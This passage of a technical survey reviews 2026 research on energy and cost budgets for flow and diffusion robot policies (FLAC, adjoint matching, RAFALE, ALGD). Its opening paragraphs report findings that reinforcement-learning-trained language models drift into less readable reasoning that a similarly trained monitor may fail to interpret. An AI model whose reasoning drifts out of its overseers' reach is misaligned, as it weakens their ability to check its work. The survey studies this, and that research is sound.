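A negative difference means that the reinforcement learning solutions were less readable. When Sullivan and Koller compared versions with matching accuracy, the differences were similar, at −0.28, −0.18 and +0.01.

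They attribute the exception to what each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen often answered correctly but then invented further questions, which lowered its score. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after the answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. On this account, a model's language drifts when its base model can't already do the task, which fits the calculation that rarer successes require more divergence. This evidence is limited, however, because it comes from only three models and one data set, and the models differ in other ways.

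Separate runs of Llama or Gemma were also worse at interpreting each other's solutions after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifts in its own direction, so a monitor with the same training might fail to interpret the model it monitors. Part of the gap between the two methods is expected, because the supervised runs were all trained to imitate the same written solutions.

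No experiment in the paper tests the trade-off between drift and reward. The closest evidence it cites comes from DeepSeek, whose R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixture made the text easier to read but lowered performance. The paper also cites a study in which leading reasoning models did considerably worse when unreadable passages were removed from their reasoning. These findings suggest that strange text can be useful to a model, but they don't rule out that the model could have learned to do the same work in plain language.

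## 2026: energy budgets for flow and diffusion policies

KL and entropy penalties require the probability of the policy's output. A language model outputs a probability for every token, but the flow and diffusion policies that researchers increasingly use for robots don't output one for an action. In 2026, several groups instead penalized these policies' control energy, which a program can measure while generating the action.

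### From noise to an action

A flow policy starts from a random point x₀, with one coordinate for each dimension of the action. A neural network takes the robot's situation s and gives a velocity v(s, x, t) for every point x and every time t from 0 to 1. The program moves the point accordingly:

dx/dt = v(s, x, t)

The point's position at t = 1 is the action. The time t is internal to the calculation, and the program runs the whole path again before each robot movement. In a flow policy, all the randomness comes from the starting point. A diffusion policy also adds fresh noise along the way, so the same starting point can lead to different actions.

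Unlike a Gaussian policy, a flow policy can split its choices between two separate good actions, because its velocities can carry half the starting points to each.

The difficulty is calculating how probable an action was. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Max-Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching and A Case Study on LQR*, use the standard formula for a flow:

log π(a|s) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫ tr(∂v/∂x) dt

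where p₀ is the density of the starting noise. The trace, tr, measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. In one dimension, a velocity of −2x has a trace of −2. It makes the distribution e² = 7.4 times narrower, so the log-density rises by 2.

To compute an action's probability exactly, a flow policy with 38 action dimensions needs 38 derivatives for the trace at every step of the path, and training must then differentiate the result. The calculation is harder for a diffusion policy because it must cover all the noisy paths that lead to the same action. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (2026) estimates the probability with two likelihood estimators and generates each action in one step. *PolicyFlow* (2026) avoids calculating the probability by encouraging velocities that spread points out like Brownian motion, the random movement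 of a particle in a fluid.

### Charging for energy

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FLAC*, also avoid the probability. Their reference process draws a starting point and then lets it wander with no drift, so the policy's velocity is itself the control. The charge is the average control energy, which they call kinetic energy:

energy(s) = E[∫ ½‖v‖² dt]

FLAC has the same two parts as soft actor-critic (SAC), with energy in place of entropy. The actor, which is the flow policy, maximises

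E[Q(s, a)] − α × energy(s)

The critic estimates Q, and its training target for one step of experience is

r + γ (Q(s′, a′) − α × energy(s′))

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action that the current policy generates there. The program uses the lower of two critics' estimates, to guard against overestimation. Charging energy in the critic as well makes the policy prefer states in which it will need little control later.

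Suppose a robot has two motors, and the starting draw is (0.3, −0.5). The network gives a velocity of (0.4, 0.2) there. The program takes half a step at that velocity, to (0.5, −0.4), and evaluates the network again, which gives a second velocity of (0.6, 0.4). It then goes back to the start and takes a full step at the second velocity, which gives the action (0.9, −0.1). Li and colleagues use this midpoint step in their own method and report that FLAC uses it too. In their version, the energy is half the squared distance from start to action, which here is ½ (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26.

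The right value of α varies between tasks and during training, so Lv and colleagues set an energy budget:

target = C × dim(A)

where dim(A) is the number of action dimensions. They use C = 0.5, by analogy with SAC's entropy target of −dim(A). If each action runs from −1 to 1, moving from the centre to the edge at constant speed takes ½ × 1² = 0.5 units of energy per dimension.

A multiplier update then adjusts α:

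new log α = log α + η (measured energy − target)

The two-motor robot has an energy target of 1. If the average energy over a batch is 1.4, α is 0.2 and η is 0.1, then log α rises by 0.04 and α becomes 0.208. With a batch average of 0.26, α would fall to 0.186. In the critic, a reward of 1, a next-state value of 50, γ = 0.99 and an energy of 1.4 give a target value of 1 + 0.99 × (50 − 0.2 × 1.4) = 50.22, compared with 50.50 without the energy penalty.

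### What the energy budget guarantees

If noise of variance ν acts along the path, the Girsanov identity turns energy into a KL divergence between paths, and the divergence between actions can't be larger:

KL(actions ‖ reference actions) ≤ energy/ν

The two-motor budget keeps the policy within 1 nat of the reference when ν = 1, but allows up to 100 nats when ν = 0.01.

As the noise disappears, the bound becomes infinite. Lv and colleagues replace it with a bound on the Wasserstein-2 distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other:

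W₂(start, actions)² ≤ 2 × energy

The midpoint step adds no noise after the start, so this weaker bound is the one that applies to it.

A small transport distance doesn't guarantee high entropy. Suppose the starting points are uniform between −1 and 1, and the flow divides this range into intervals of length 0.1 and shrinks each one around its midpoint to a length of one billionth. No point moves more than 0.05, and the energy is only about 0.0004, but the entropy drops from 0.69 nats to −17.7.

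Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they have no entropy guarantee for noise-free flows. They argue that counterexamples need extreme local compression, while neural networks tend to learn smooth functions. However, a policy can lose its randomness smoothly, by contracting all starting points towards a single action. The table shows how much energy per dimension this contraction takes in a noise-free flow. It covers two starting distributions because the paper describes the starting noise as uniform in one place and standard Gaussian in another.

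| Action that every start leads to | Energy, uniform start | Energy, Gaussian start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (centre) | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| 1 (edge) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

At C = 0.5, the budget therefore lets the policy always take the central action. At C = 1, it lets the policy settle on any single action in the range. (If the program squashes the network's output into the range afterwards, extreme actions cost more than the table shows.)

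The automatic α doesn't prevent this. Li and colleagues prove that, without noise, the optimal policy sends each start x₀ to the action that maximises

Q(s, a) − ½α‖a − x₀‖²

The energy budget preserves randomness only where good actions are far from the start. Suppose there is one action dimension, the start is Gaussian, and Q = −½k(a − m)², so the best action is m. The optimum moves each start a fraction k/(k + α) of the way to m. If m = 1, an energy of 0.5 corresponds to a fraction of 0.71, which leaves 29% of the original spread. If m = 0, the energy stays below 0.5 for every positive α, so the update keeps lowering α and the spread shrinks towards zero.

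Lower energy does not always mean more diverse behaviour, as the contraction to the centre shows. The lay summary of *FLAC* on the conference's website describes the two as naturally corresponding, which is reasonable as a tendency when the alternative is a long push towards one distant action.

### Testing FLAC's closed form

Lv and colleagues also give a formula for the optimal distribution of actions:

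π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

where π₀ is the distribution of actions under the reference process. This is the familiar exponential tilt. Since energy is ν times the path divergence, charging α per unit of energy means β = αν. If π₀ is nearly uniform, the formula gives the same policy as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The formula is not generally correct for the stated problem, which fixes the distribution of starting points. The proof minimises over all distributions of paths, including those with a different starting distribution. The resulting policy would shift its starting noise toward values that lead to higher reward.

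He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies*, derive the optimum with the start fixed. Each start needs its own normaliser:

Z(s, x₀) = E[exp(Q(s, a)/β)]

averaged over reference paths from x₀. The optimal action distribution is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) × E[p(a|x₀) / Z(s, x₀)]

where p(a|x₀) is the probability that the reference process ends at a, and the expectation is over starts. If Z is the same for every start, it moves outside the average and leaves the simple tilt. Otherwise the two distributions of paths differ.

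For example, suppose there are two equally likely starts, left and right, and two actions, A and B. The reference process goes from the left start to A 90% of the time and to B 10% of the time. From the right start, the probabilities are reversed. A is worth 0, B is worth 2, and β = 1.

| | Z | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Left start | 1.64 | 45% |
| Right start | 6.75 | 99% |
| Both, with the start fixed | – | 72% |
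| Simple tilt | 4.19 | 88% |

To reach 88%, the policy would have to start on the right 80% of the time. Because its starting distribution is fixed, it needs a large correction whenever it starts on the left, and with this control-energy penalty it often ends up with A instead.

He and colleagues show that the loss from fixing the start also bounds the error in the action distribution. The loss is log E[Z] − E[log Z], which is 0.23 nats in the example, while the divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.10 nats. They expect the loss to be small when the policy can steer typical starts to good actions. They treat the choice of start as a design decision that shapes what a limited network learns.

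The mistake doesn't affect FLAC's training, which never uses the closed form, but it does affect the interpretation of the result as a maximum-entropy policy. The discrepancy is largest without noise. As ν approaches zero with α fixed, β also approaches zero, and the simple tilt would put all its probability on the best action, whereas the optimum that Li and colleagues derive still sends different starting points to different actions.

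### Evidence from simulated robots

Lv and colleagues tested FLAC on seven DMControl tasks with a simulated dog or humanoid, and on twelve HumanoidBench tasks with a model of the Unitree H1 robot. The energy target was half the number of action dimensions, which made it 19 for the dog (38 dimensions) and 9.5 for the H1 (19 dimensions). Each run lasted a million steps. FLAC and the other model-free methods had five runs per task, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it, had three.

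FLAC matched or beat every rival on the DMControl tasks and all but a few HumanoidBench tasks, where TD-MPC2 did better. FLAC used two network evaluations per action, while SAC-Flow used four and DIME, a diffusion policy that uses a bound on entropy, used 16. DIME did not learn well with only two. With four or ten evaluations, FLAC learned faster early in training but reached about the same final performance. FLAC probably needs few evaluations because the energy penalty favours short, nearly straight paths, which a program can follow accurately in one step.

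These results show that FLAC is competitive and needs little compute, but the experiments on the budget itself are narrower. On the H1 walking task, FLAC did poorly at C = 0 and C = 0.1, and well from C = 0.5 to C = 2.5. The failure at zero is expected, since a policy with no energy can only act at random, and it confirms that the energy penalty restrains the policy. The good results at the highest settings don't show that restraint is useful, because those budgets can be loose enough to let the policy collapse onto one action.

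A small test with eight goals, arranged in a ring of radius 4 around the starting noise, gives more direct evidence that the energy penalty can preserve variety. A flow trained on reward alone went to a single goal with an energy of 13.0, while FLAC reached all eight with an energy of 3.1. The layout favors the method because, in a noise-free flow, sending every start to the same goal takes an energy of at least 9, while sending each start to its nearest goal takes about 4.

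Lv and colleagues also found that automatic tuning did better than fixed α on both the H1 walking and running tasks. During training, α first fell and then rose, which they interpret as a shift from pursuing reward to protecting exploration. The update rule offers a simpler explanation. A new network usually produces small velocities, so the energy starts below target and α falls. As the critic learns larger differences between actions, the policy produces larger velocities, the energy exceeds the target, and α rises.

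Another limitation, which Lv and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same penalty applies to every action dimension, even though a robot may need more precise control of its ankles than of its arms.

### Adjoint matching from a fixed start

*Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (Thilges, Celik and colleagues, June 2026) avoids the problem with the normaliser by starting every path at x₀ = 0 and adding noise along the way. With only one starting point, each situation has only one normaliser, so the simple tilt is exactly right.

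They also choose a squashing function that turns the reference's Gaussian endpoints into uniform actions between −1 and 1. With the control u measured in units of the noise, this gives a real lower bound on entropy:

H(π) ≥ d log 2 − E[∫ ½‖u‖² dt]

where d is the number of action dimensions and d log 2 is the entropy of uniform actions. Each unit of energy therefore removes at most one nat of entropy. For the robot with two motors, an energy of 1 guarantees an entropy of at least 0.39 nats. To guarantee SAC's usual target of −1 per dimension, the energy must not exceed 1.69 per dimension. The bound is exact at the optimum, and the method can use it to tune α automatically.

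The training procedure is different too. FLAC works out how the action would change if each velocity changed, which means sending gradients back through every step of the path. Adjoint matching turns the problem into ordinary regression:

1. The policy generates an endpoint x₁, and the program squashes it into an action.
2. The critic gives the gradient of Q with respect to x₁, the direction in which a small change would most increase the action's value.
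3. The program draws intermediate points from the reference process, given that it starts at 0 and ends at x₁. If the noise variance is 1, the point at time t has mean t x₁ and variance t(1 − t) in each dimension.
4. The network learns to output the gradient divided by α at these points.

For example, if α is 0.2 and Q rises by 0.6 per unit of x₁, the regression target for the control is 3. Many endpoints can follow from the same intermediate point, so the network learns the average gradient across them. The endpoints change as the policy changes, and the procedure repeats, with the optimal control as its only stable solution.

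Because the program can draw intermediate points directly, the length of the path barely affects how long an update takes. The table shows that on a simple balancing task, updating a Gaussian policy took 948 milliseconds per training iteration.

| Training method | 16 steps | 128 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint matching | 994 ms | 991 ms |
| Gradients through the path | 9,944 ms | 71,659 ms |

Generating actions still takes longer with more steps. Collecting experience on this task took 404 milliseconds with 16 steps and 2,738 with 128.

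Thilges and colleagues tested the method on 63 tasks where the policy learns from fresh experience and on seven DMControl dog and humanoid tasks where it reuses stored experience, with ten runs each. It matched DIME on the DMControl tasks. With fresh experience, it clearly beat all the other methods on HumanoidBench. On another set of humanoid tasks, REPPO, a Gaussian method, scored slightly higher unless the new policy generated 16 candidate actions and took the one with the highest critic value.

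Learning from fresh experience also required a trust region, which limits the squared difference between the new control and the previous one. Performance dropped sharply without it. The energy penalty can't replace the trust region because it limits distance from noise, not the size of an update.

The paper doesn't compare the method with FLAC experimentally. The saving from regression would be smaller against FLAC, because FLAC's paths need only two network evaluations. The method's clearer advantage over FLAC is theoretical, since it has the right optimum and an entropy guarantee, while FLAC's noise-free step has neither.

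### A pretrained generator as the reference

Both methods use noise as the reference process, so a policy with zero control energy acts at random. Their energy budgets can preserve exploration, but preserving trusted behaviour requires a trusted generator as the reference, such as a policy trained on recordings of skilled operators.

Let v₀ be the drift of the pretrained generator and v that of the learned one, with the same noise variance ν. The control is then v − v₀, and the Girsanov identity gives

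KL(learned paths ‖ pretrained paths) = (1/ν) E[∫ ½‖v − v₀‖² dt]

The penalty is now half the squared difference between the two drifts. Suppose the pretrained drift v₀ is 1, the learned drift v is 1.2, and ν = 1 throughout the path. The learned policy's divergence from the pretrained one is then 0.02 nats, although its energy relative to noise is 0.72. If v dropped to zero, FLAC's penalty would also be zero, but the divergence from the pretrained policy would be 0.5 nats.

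The starting noise causes the same problem as before. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) studied it in image generators in *Adjoint Matching* and call it the initial value function bias. If the pretrained generator's output depends on its starting noise, some starts tend to earn more reward than others, and the optimum is no longer the simple tilt. In the extreme case, the generator adds no later noise and the start completely determines the output. Any change to the model then has infinite KL divergence, so a KL penalty would prevent any change.

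Earlier researchers had trained a second model to choose better starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead add so much noise early in the path that the output becomes independent of the start. For a flow that moves in a straight line from noise to data, the variance is

ν(t) = 2(1 − t)/t

which is infinite at the start and zero at the end. They adjust the drift to compensate, so the pretrained model still produces the same distribution of outputs. In the example with two starts, both would now lead to A and B equally often under the reference. Z would be 4.19 for each, and the policy would pick B 88% of the time, as the tilt requires.

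With this noise, the adjusted drift changes by twice as much as the velocity v, so the charge per unit of time becomes

‖v − v₀‖² × t/(1 − t)

The same change in velocity requires 81 times as much control energy at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1, because little noise remains by then. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that fine-tuning must use this noise schedule if the model is to sample from the tilted distribution afterwards with any amount of noise, including none.

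Their training procedure was the model for the one Thilges and colleagues use, but it has an extra step. A pretrained drift can amplify or redirect a small change before it reaches the output, so the procedure propagates the reward gradient from the output back through the pretrained model before each regression. Thilges and colleagues can skip this step because their reference has no drift, which leaves the gradient unchanged. They describe a related method, QAM, which fine-tunes robot policies pretrained on recorded behaviour. QAM also needs the backward calculation, and its users tune the temperature separately for each task.

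A budget relative to a trusted generator still has the usual weakness of a KL budget, because a harmful action that the generator almost never produces can become common even when the divergence is small.

Other researchers keep the flow free of noise and give up the exact tilt. In *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) add a learned velocity to that of a pretrained image generator. They report much faster convergence because they avoid the very large early noise. Their penalty can be any suitable increasing function of the added velocity's size, such as its fourth power. They also train only the last part of the path, which cut the time per update from 345 to 32 seconds on one model.

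Without noise, the squared difference in velocity again limits only transport distance. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, use the bound

W₂(learned, pretrained)² ≤ exp(2L) × E[∫ ‖v − v₀‖² dt]

where L limits how sharply the pretrained velocity changes from one point to the next. If the reference doesn't move at all, L is zero and the formula reduces to FLAC's bound. If L = 3, the right-hand side is 403 times larger, because the pretrained flow can pull apart two points that were once close together. A small energy budget may then allow a large change in the output, so designers would need to compare the outputs themselves.

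## 2026: an energy budget and a cost budget together

An energy budget limits how hard a flow policy steers away from noise, but not how much harm its actions cause. RAFALE (Reparameterized Augmented-Lagrangian Flow Actor with Least Energy; Li et al., September 2026) adds a cost budget. It trains a flow policy while adjusting two weights, α on control energy and λ on cost.

### Two weights and two signals

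For each starting draw x₀, the policy generates an action a in one midpoint step. Training minimises the average of

−Q_r(s, a) + charge(Q_c(s, a)) + ½α‖a − x₀‖²

where Q_r and Q_c are learned estimates of future reward and future cost. The last term is α times the control energy of the step.

FLAC's tuning rule adjusts the weight α using the average energy in the current batch. The target is 1.125 per action dimension, compared with 0.5 in FLAC. The starting noise is Gaussian, clipped to between −1 and 1, and the program measures the energy before squashing the result into the allowed range. This makes the target loose enough that a policy can send every noise sample to the same action and still meet it, provided that the action is no more than about 87% of the way from the centre of the range to its edge.

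Li and colleagues adjust λ using the average measured cost of up to ten recently completed episodes. λ rises if this average exceeds the budget and falls otherwise. The update does not use the cost estimate Q_c, but Q_c determines which actions λ discourages. Because Q_c discounts later costs, they convert the budget to the same units, so a budget of 10 per 1,000-step episode becomes h = 1.

### A charge with a threshold

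An ordinary Lagrangian charges every action λ per unit of cost. RAFALE uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in constrained optimisation since the 1970s. Apart from a constant, its charge is

(ρ/2) (Q_c − τ)² if Q_c is above τ, and 0 otherwise

where τ = h − λ/ρ, and ρ sets how steeply the charge grows. Raising λ lowers the threshold τ, so more actions pay and those already paying pay more.

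Suppose a robot can move slowly, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, or fast, with a reward of 15 and a cost of 8. Let h = 4 and ρ = 0.5.

| λ | Threshold τ | Charge, slow | Charge, fast | Net reward, slow | Net reward, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 9 | −1 |

The fast action has a penalty even at λ = 0, but it is too small to change the choice. At λ = 1, the policy chooses the slow action, which has no penalty.

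Above the threshold, each additional unit of cost increases the penalty by λ + ρ(Q_c − h). λ accumulates past excesses, while the augmented Lagrangian's ρ(Q_c − h) term responds to the current one, like the proportional term in a PID controller. Unlike that term, it acts on each action separately, using the estimated cost.

In the experiments, the untouched region disappears at a small value of λ. Li and colleagues used ρ = 0.1, so for h = 1 the threshold is 1 − 10λ, which is negative once λ exceeds 0.1. True costs can't be negative, so every action with an accurate cost estimate is then penalized. On the Walker2d task, λ started at about 1.65, which puts the threshold at −15.5.

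### From paths to actions

Li and colleagues prove three theorems about a single policy update, with the estimates and both weights held fixed. The first two assume noise of variance ν along the path.

The first theorem turns the choice of a path into a choice of an action. Rewards and costs depend only on where the path ends, so for the best policy from a given start, the path divergence equals the endpoint divergence. From a start x₀, the reference process ends at a Gaussian with mean x₀ and variance ν. Writing out the divergence from this Gaussian gives a charge for distance and a bonus for entropy. For each start, the best distribution of actions q therefore minimises, up to a constant,

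E[−Q_r + charge + ½α‖a − x₀‖²] − αν H(q)

According to the second theorem, the solution is the reward-only policy from the same start, with each action's probability multiplied by exp(−charge/β), where β = αν, and then renormalised. Actions below the threshold have a factor of 1, so their odds relative to each other don't change. If the only actions are a slow one at −1 and a fast one at +1, the start is 0 and β = 2, the robot moves fast 92% of the time without a constraint, 62% at λ = 0, 12% at λ = 1 and 0.7% at λ = 2. The rule holds for each start separately, but the odds between two uncharged actions can still change when averaged over starts, because the constraint removes more probability from some starts than from others.

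The third theorem covers the limit as ν approaches zero with α fixed. The entropy bonus vanishes, and each start goes to the action with the lowest total of lost reward, cost charge and distance charge. With α = 1 and λ = 1, the robot moves fast only if x₀ is above 2, which happens 2.3% of the time for a standard Gaussian start. The only remaining randomness is in the starting draw. If actions are continuous and the objective is smooth, different starts lead to different actions, but these can be extremely close together. RAFALE trains this noise-free version, so it has no entropy guarantee, like FLAC.

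### How the weights can interfere

Raising α can undo part of what λ achieves. If α rises from 1 to 3 in the noise-free example while λ stays at 1, the robot moves fast whenever x₀ is above 0.67. This happens 25% of the time instead of 2.3%, because the larger penalty on distance keeps more starting points at the nearer action.

If the safe actions lie far from the starting noise, λ and α can drive each other up. A higher λ pushes the policy towards the safe actions, which raises the energy above its target. α then rises and pulls the policy back, so the measured cost stays high and λ rises further. If the safe actions lie near the starting noise, a higher λ lowers the energy, and the two budgets are compatible. Six of the seven test tasks limit a robot's speed. Small motor commands probably keep a robot slow, so these tasks may be easy cases for combining the two budgets.

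RAFALE updates λ every 2,000 environment steps and, on most tasks, updates α about 1,000 times in between. This gives α some time to adjust to each new λ, which should reduce interference between the two. But the theorems don't show that the two weights converge when they and the estimates all change together.

### ALGD: the same charge for a diffusion policy

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALGD, which applies the same charge to a diffusion policy. Its target gives each action a probability proportional to exp((Q_r − charge)/β). To sample from this target, the network must learn the score, the direction in which log-probability rises fastest, at every noise level. ALGD estimates the score by drawing six candidate actions around a noisy one, weighting them by their probability under the target,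 and averaging their gradients. RAFALE doesn't need this estimate because it sends the gradient directly through its two network evaluations. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, ALGD took about 2.6 times as long to train as CAL, a method with a Gaussian policy.

The more important difference for a budget is that ALGD adjusts λ by comparing the estimated cost with the limit, while RAFALE uses the measured cost. If the budget is 10 and episodes actually cost 20, but the estimate corresponds to 8, ALGD would lower λ and RAFALE would raise it. ALGD averages six cost estimators to reduce such errors, but they learn from the same data and can share a bias.

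Cheng and colleagues also claim that the quadratic penalty leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the optimal λ. Their proof assumes that every action the policy takes meets the limit, but the problem limits only the average cost. In the two-action example, moving fast a third of the time gives an average cost of exactly 4. An ordinary Lagrangian with β = 2 needs λ = 1.06 to produce this mixture. At the same λ, the policy from the augmented version moves fast only 10% of the time. An adaptive λ would fall to 0.53 and restore the mixture, so the budget can still work. With more actions, however, the quadratic penalty favours moderate costs over a mixture of very low and very high ones, so the final policy can differ from the original optimum.

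The penalty seems to steady training. With an ordinary Lagrangian, ALGD's λ oscillated and the policy repeatedly exceeded the limit. Values of ρ from 0.5 to 2 worked best. Larger values concentrated the weights on very few candidates, which reduced exploration.

### Seven simulated tasks

Li and colleagues tested RAFALE on seven simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Six were locomotion tasks with a cost budget of 10, where cost is the number of steps above a speed limit. The seventh, CarGoal, is a navigation task with a cost budget of 25. They ran each method five times per task. RESPO and RCRL aim for no violation in any state, which is stricter than staying within a budget.

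| Method | Policy | Tasks with mean final cost within budget | Runs within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFALE | flow | 7 of 7 | 34 of 35 |
| RESPO | Gaussian | 6 of 7 | 27 of 35 |
| CAL | Gaussian | 3 of 7 | 22 of 35 |
| ALGD | diffusion | 3 of 7 | 22 of 35 |
| RCRL | Gaussian | 2 of 7 | 28 of 35 |

RCRL ranks last when counted by task but second when counted by run, because a single bad run can push a task's mean cost over the budget. On HalfCheetah, four of its five runs met the budget, but its mean cost was 195. RAFALE's only failed run was on HalfCheetah and ended at a cost of 10.9.

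Among results within budget, RAFALE had the highest reward on all six locomotion tasks. On Humanoid, its reward was 6,513, compared with 5,380 for RESPO. On Hopper, CAL and ALGD had slightly higher rewards than RAFALE but exceeded the budget. On CarGoal, RESPO reached a higher reward than RAFALE, 20.0 compared with 18.3, but it used nine times as many steps. After one million steps, the number RAFALE used, RESPO's reward was only 3.3 and its cost was 38.8.

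An adaptive λ didn't remove the need for hand tuning. Li and colleagues set a cap on λ for each task, ranging from 0.5 to 16.5, and λ acts as a fixed penalty whenever it is at its cap. They also gave λ a higher initial value on two of the tasks. On Swimmer that value was 0.3999828, which presumably came from an earlier run.

ALGD did worse in this rerun than in its own paper, where it met the limit on every task. Some of the tasks and budgets differed, and the rerun used four candidate actions instead of six. Boyang Li worked on both methods, which makes a careless rerun less likely.

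### What the ablations separate

Li and colleagues tested the form of the constraint by comparing the augmented penalty with the ordinary Lagrangian and with a hinge penalty. The hinge keeps the threshold but adds a constant λ per unit of cost above it.

| | Augmented | Hinge | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward, Hopper | 1,655 | 1,547 | 1,208 |
| Final reward, Walker2d | 3,177 | 3,075 | 2,939 |
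| Final reward, Humanoid | 6,513 | 6,540 | 6,543 |
| Peak cost, Walker2d | 126 | 390 | 444 |
| Peak cost, Humanoid | 82 | 129 | 147 |
| Runs within budget at the end | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 14 of 15 |

They infer that both the threshold and the way the penalty grows above it matter. But λ stays at zero for the first 200,000 steps in all three versions, so the hinge and the ordinary Lagrangian apply no penalty during that time, while the augmented version already penalizes estimated costs above h. Part of its advantage may therefore come from the delay in λ. Repeating the comparison with λ adjusting from the first step would show how much.

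Even the augmented version exceeded its budget of 10 during training. The average excess per episode over all of training was about 46 on Hopper, 20 on Walker2d and 11 on Humanoid, with policies within budget counted as zero.

The evidence for the flow policy itself is weaker. On the same three tasks, 12 of 15 runs ended within budget with a Gaussian policy, and 13 of 15 did with a mixture of eight Gaussians. Rewards were nearly equal on Walker2d and Humanoid, and the mixture also matched the flow policy on Hopper. The Gaussian policies used an entropy bonus and the flow policy used the energy charge, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the policy type from that of the regulariser. Neither ablation varies the energy target, so they don't show how much the energy budget contributes.

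### Replacing the cost budget

A policy that meets its cost budget can still break the speed limit in every episode. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) drops both budgets and trains a diffusion policy on an estimate of the worst future violation. Where the policy can still avoid a violation, training favours high-reward actions among those the estimate classifies as safe. Elsewhere, it favours actions that reduce the worst violation.

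On HalfCheetah, this method had a mean cost of 0.0 and a reward of 2,754, compared with 3.5 and 3,025 for RAFALE in separate experiments. On Swimmer, this method had a cost of 0.5 and a reward of 45, compared with 5.4 and 93 for RAFALE. The same study reran ALGD with a budget of 25, which ALGD exceeded on HalfCheetah (42.0) but not on Swimmer (6.5).

The stricter rule depends entirely on the learned estimate. If the estimate's error has a known bound, designers can require that much extra margin before treating an action as safe. Li and colleagues have no such bound for their trained networks and used no margin in their experiments.
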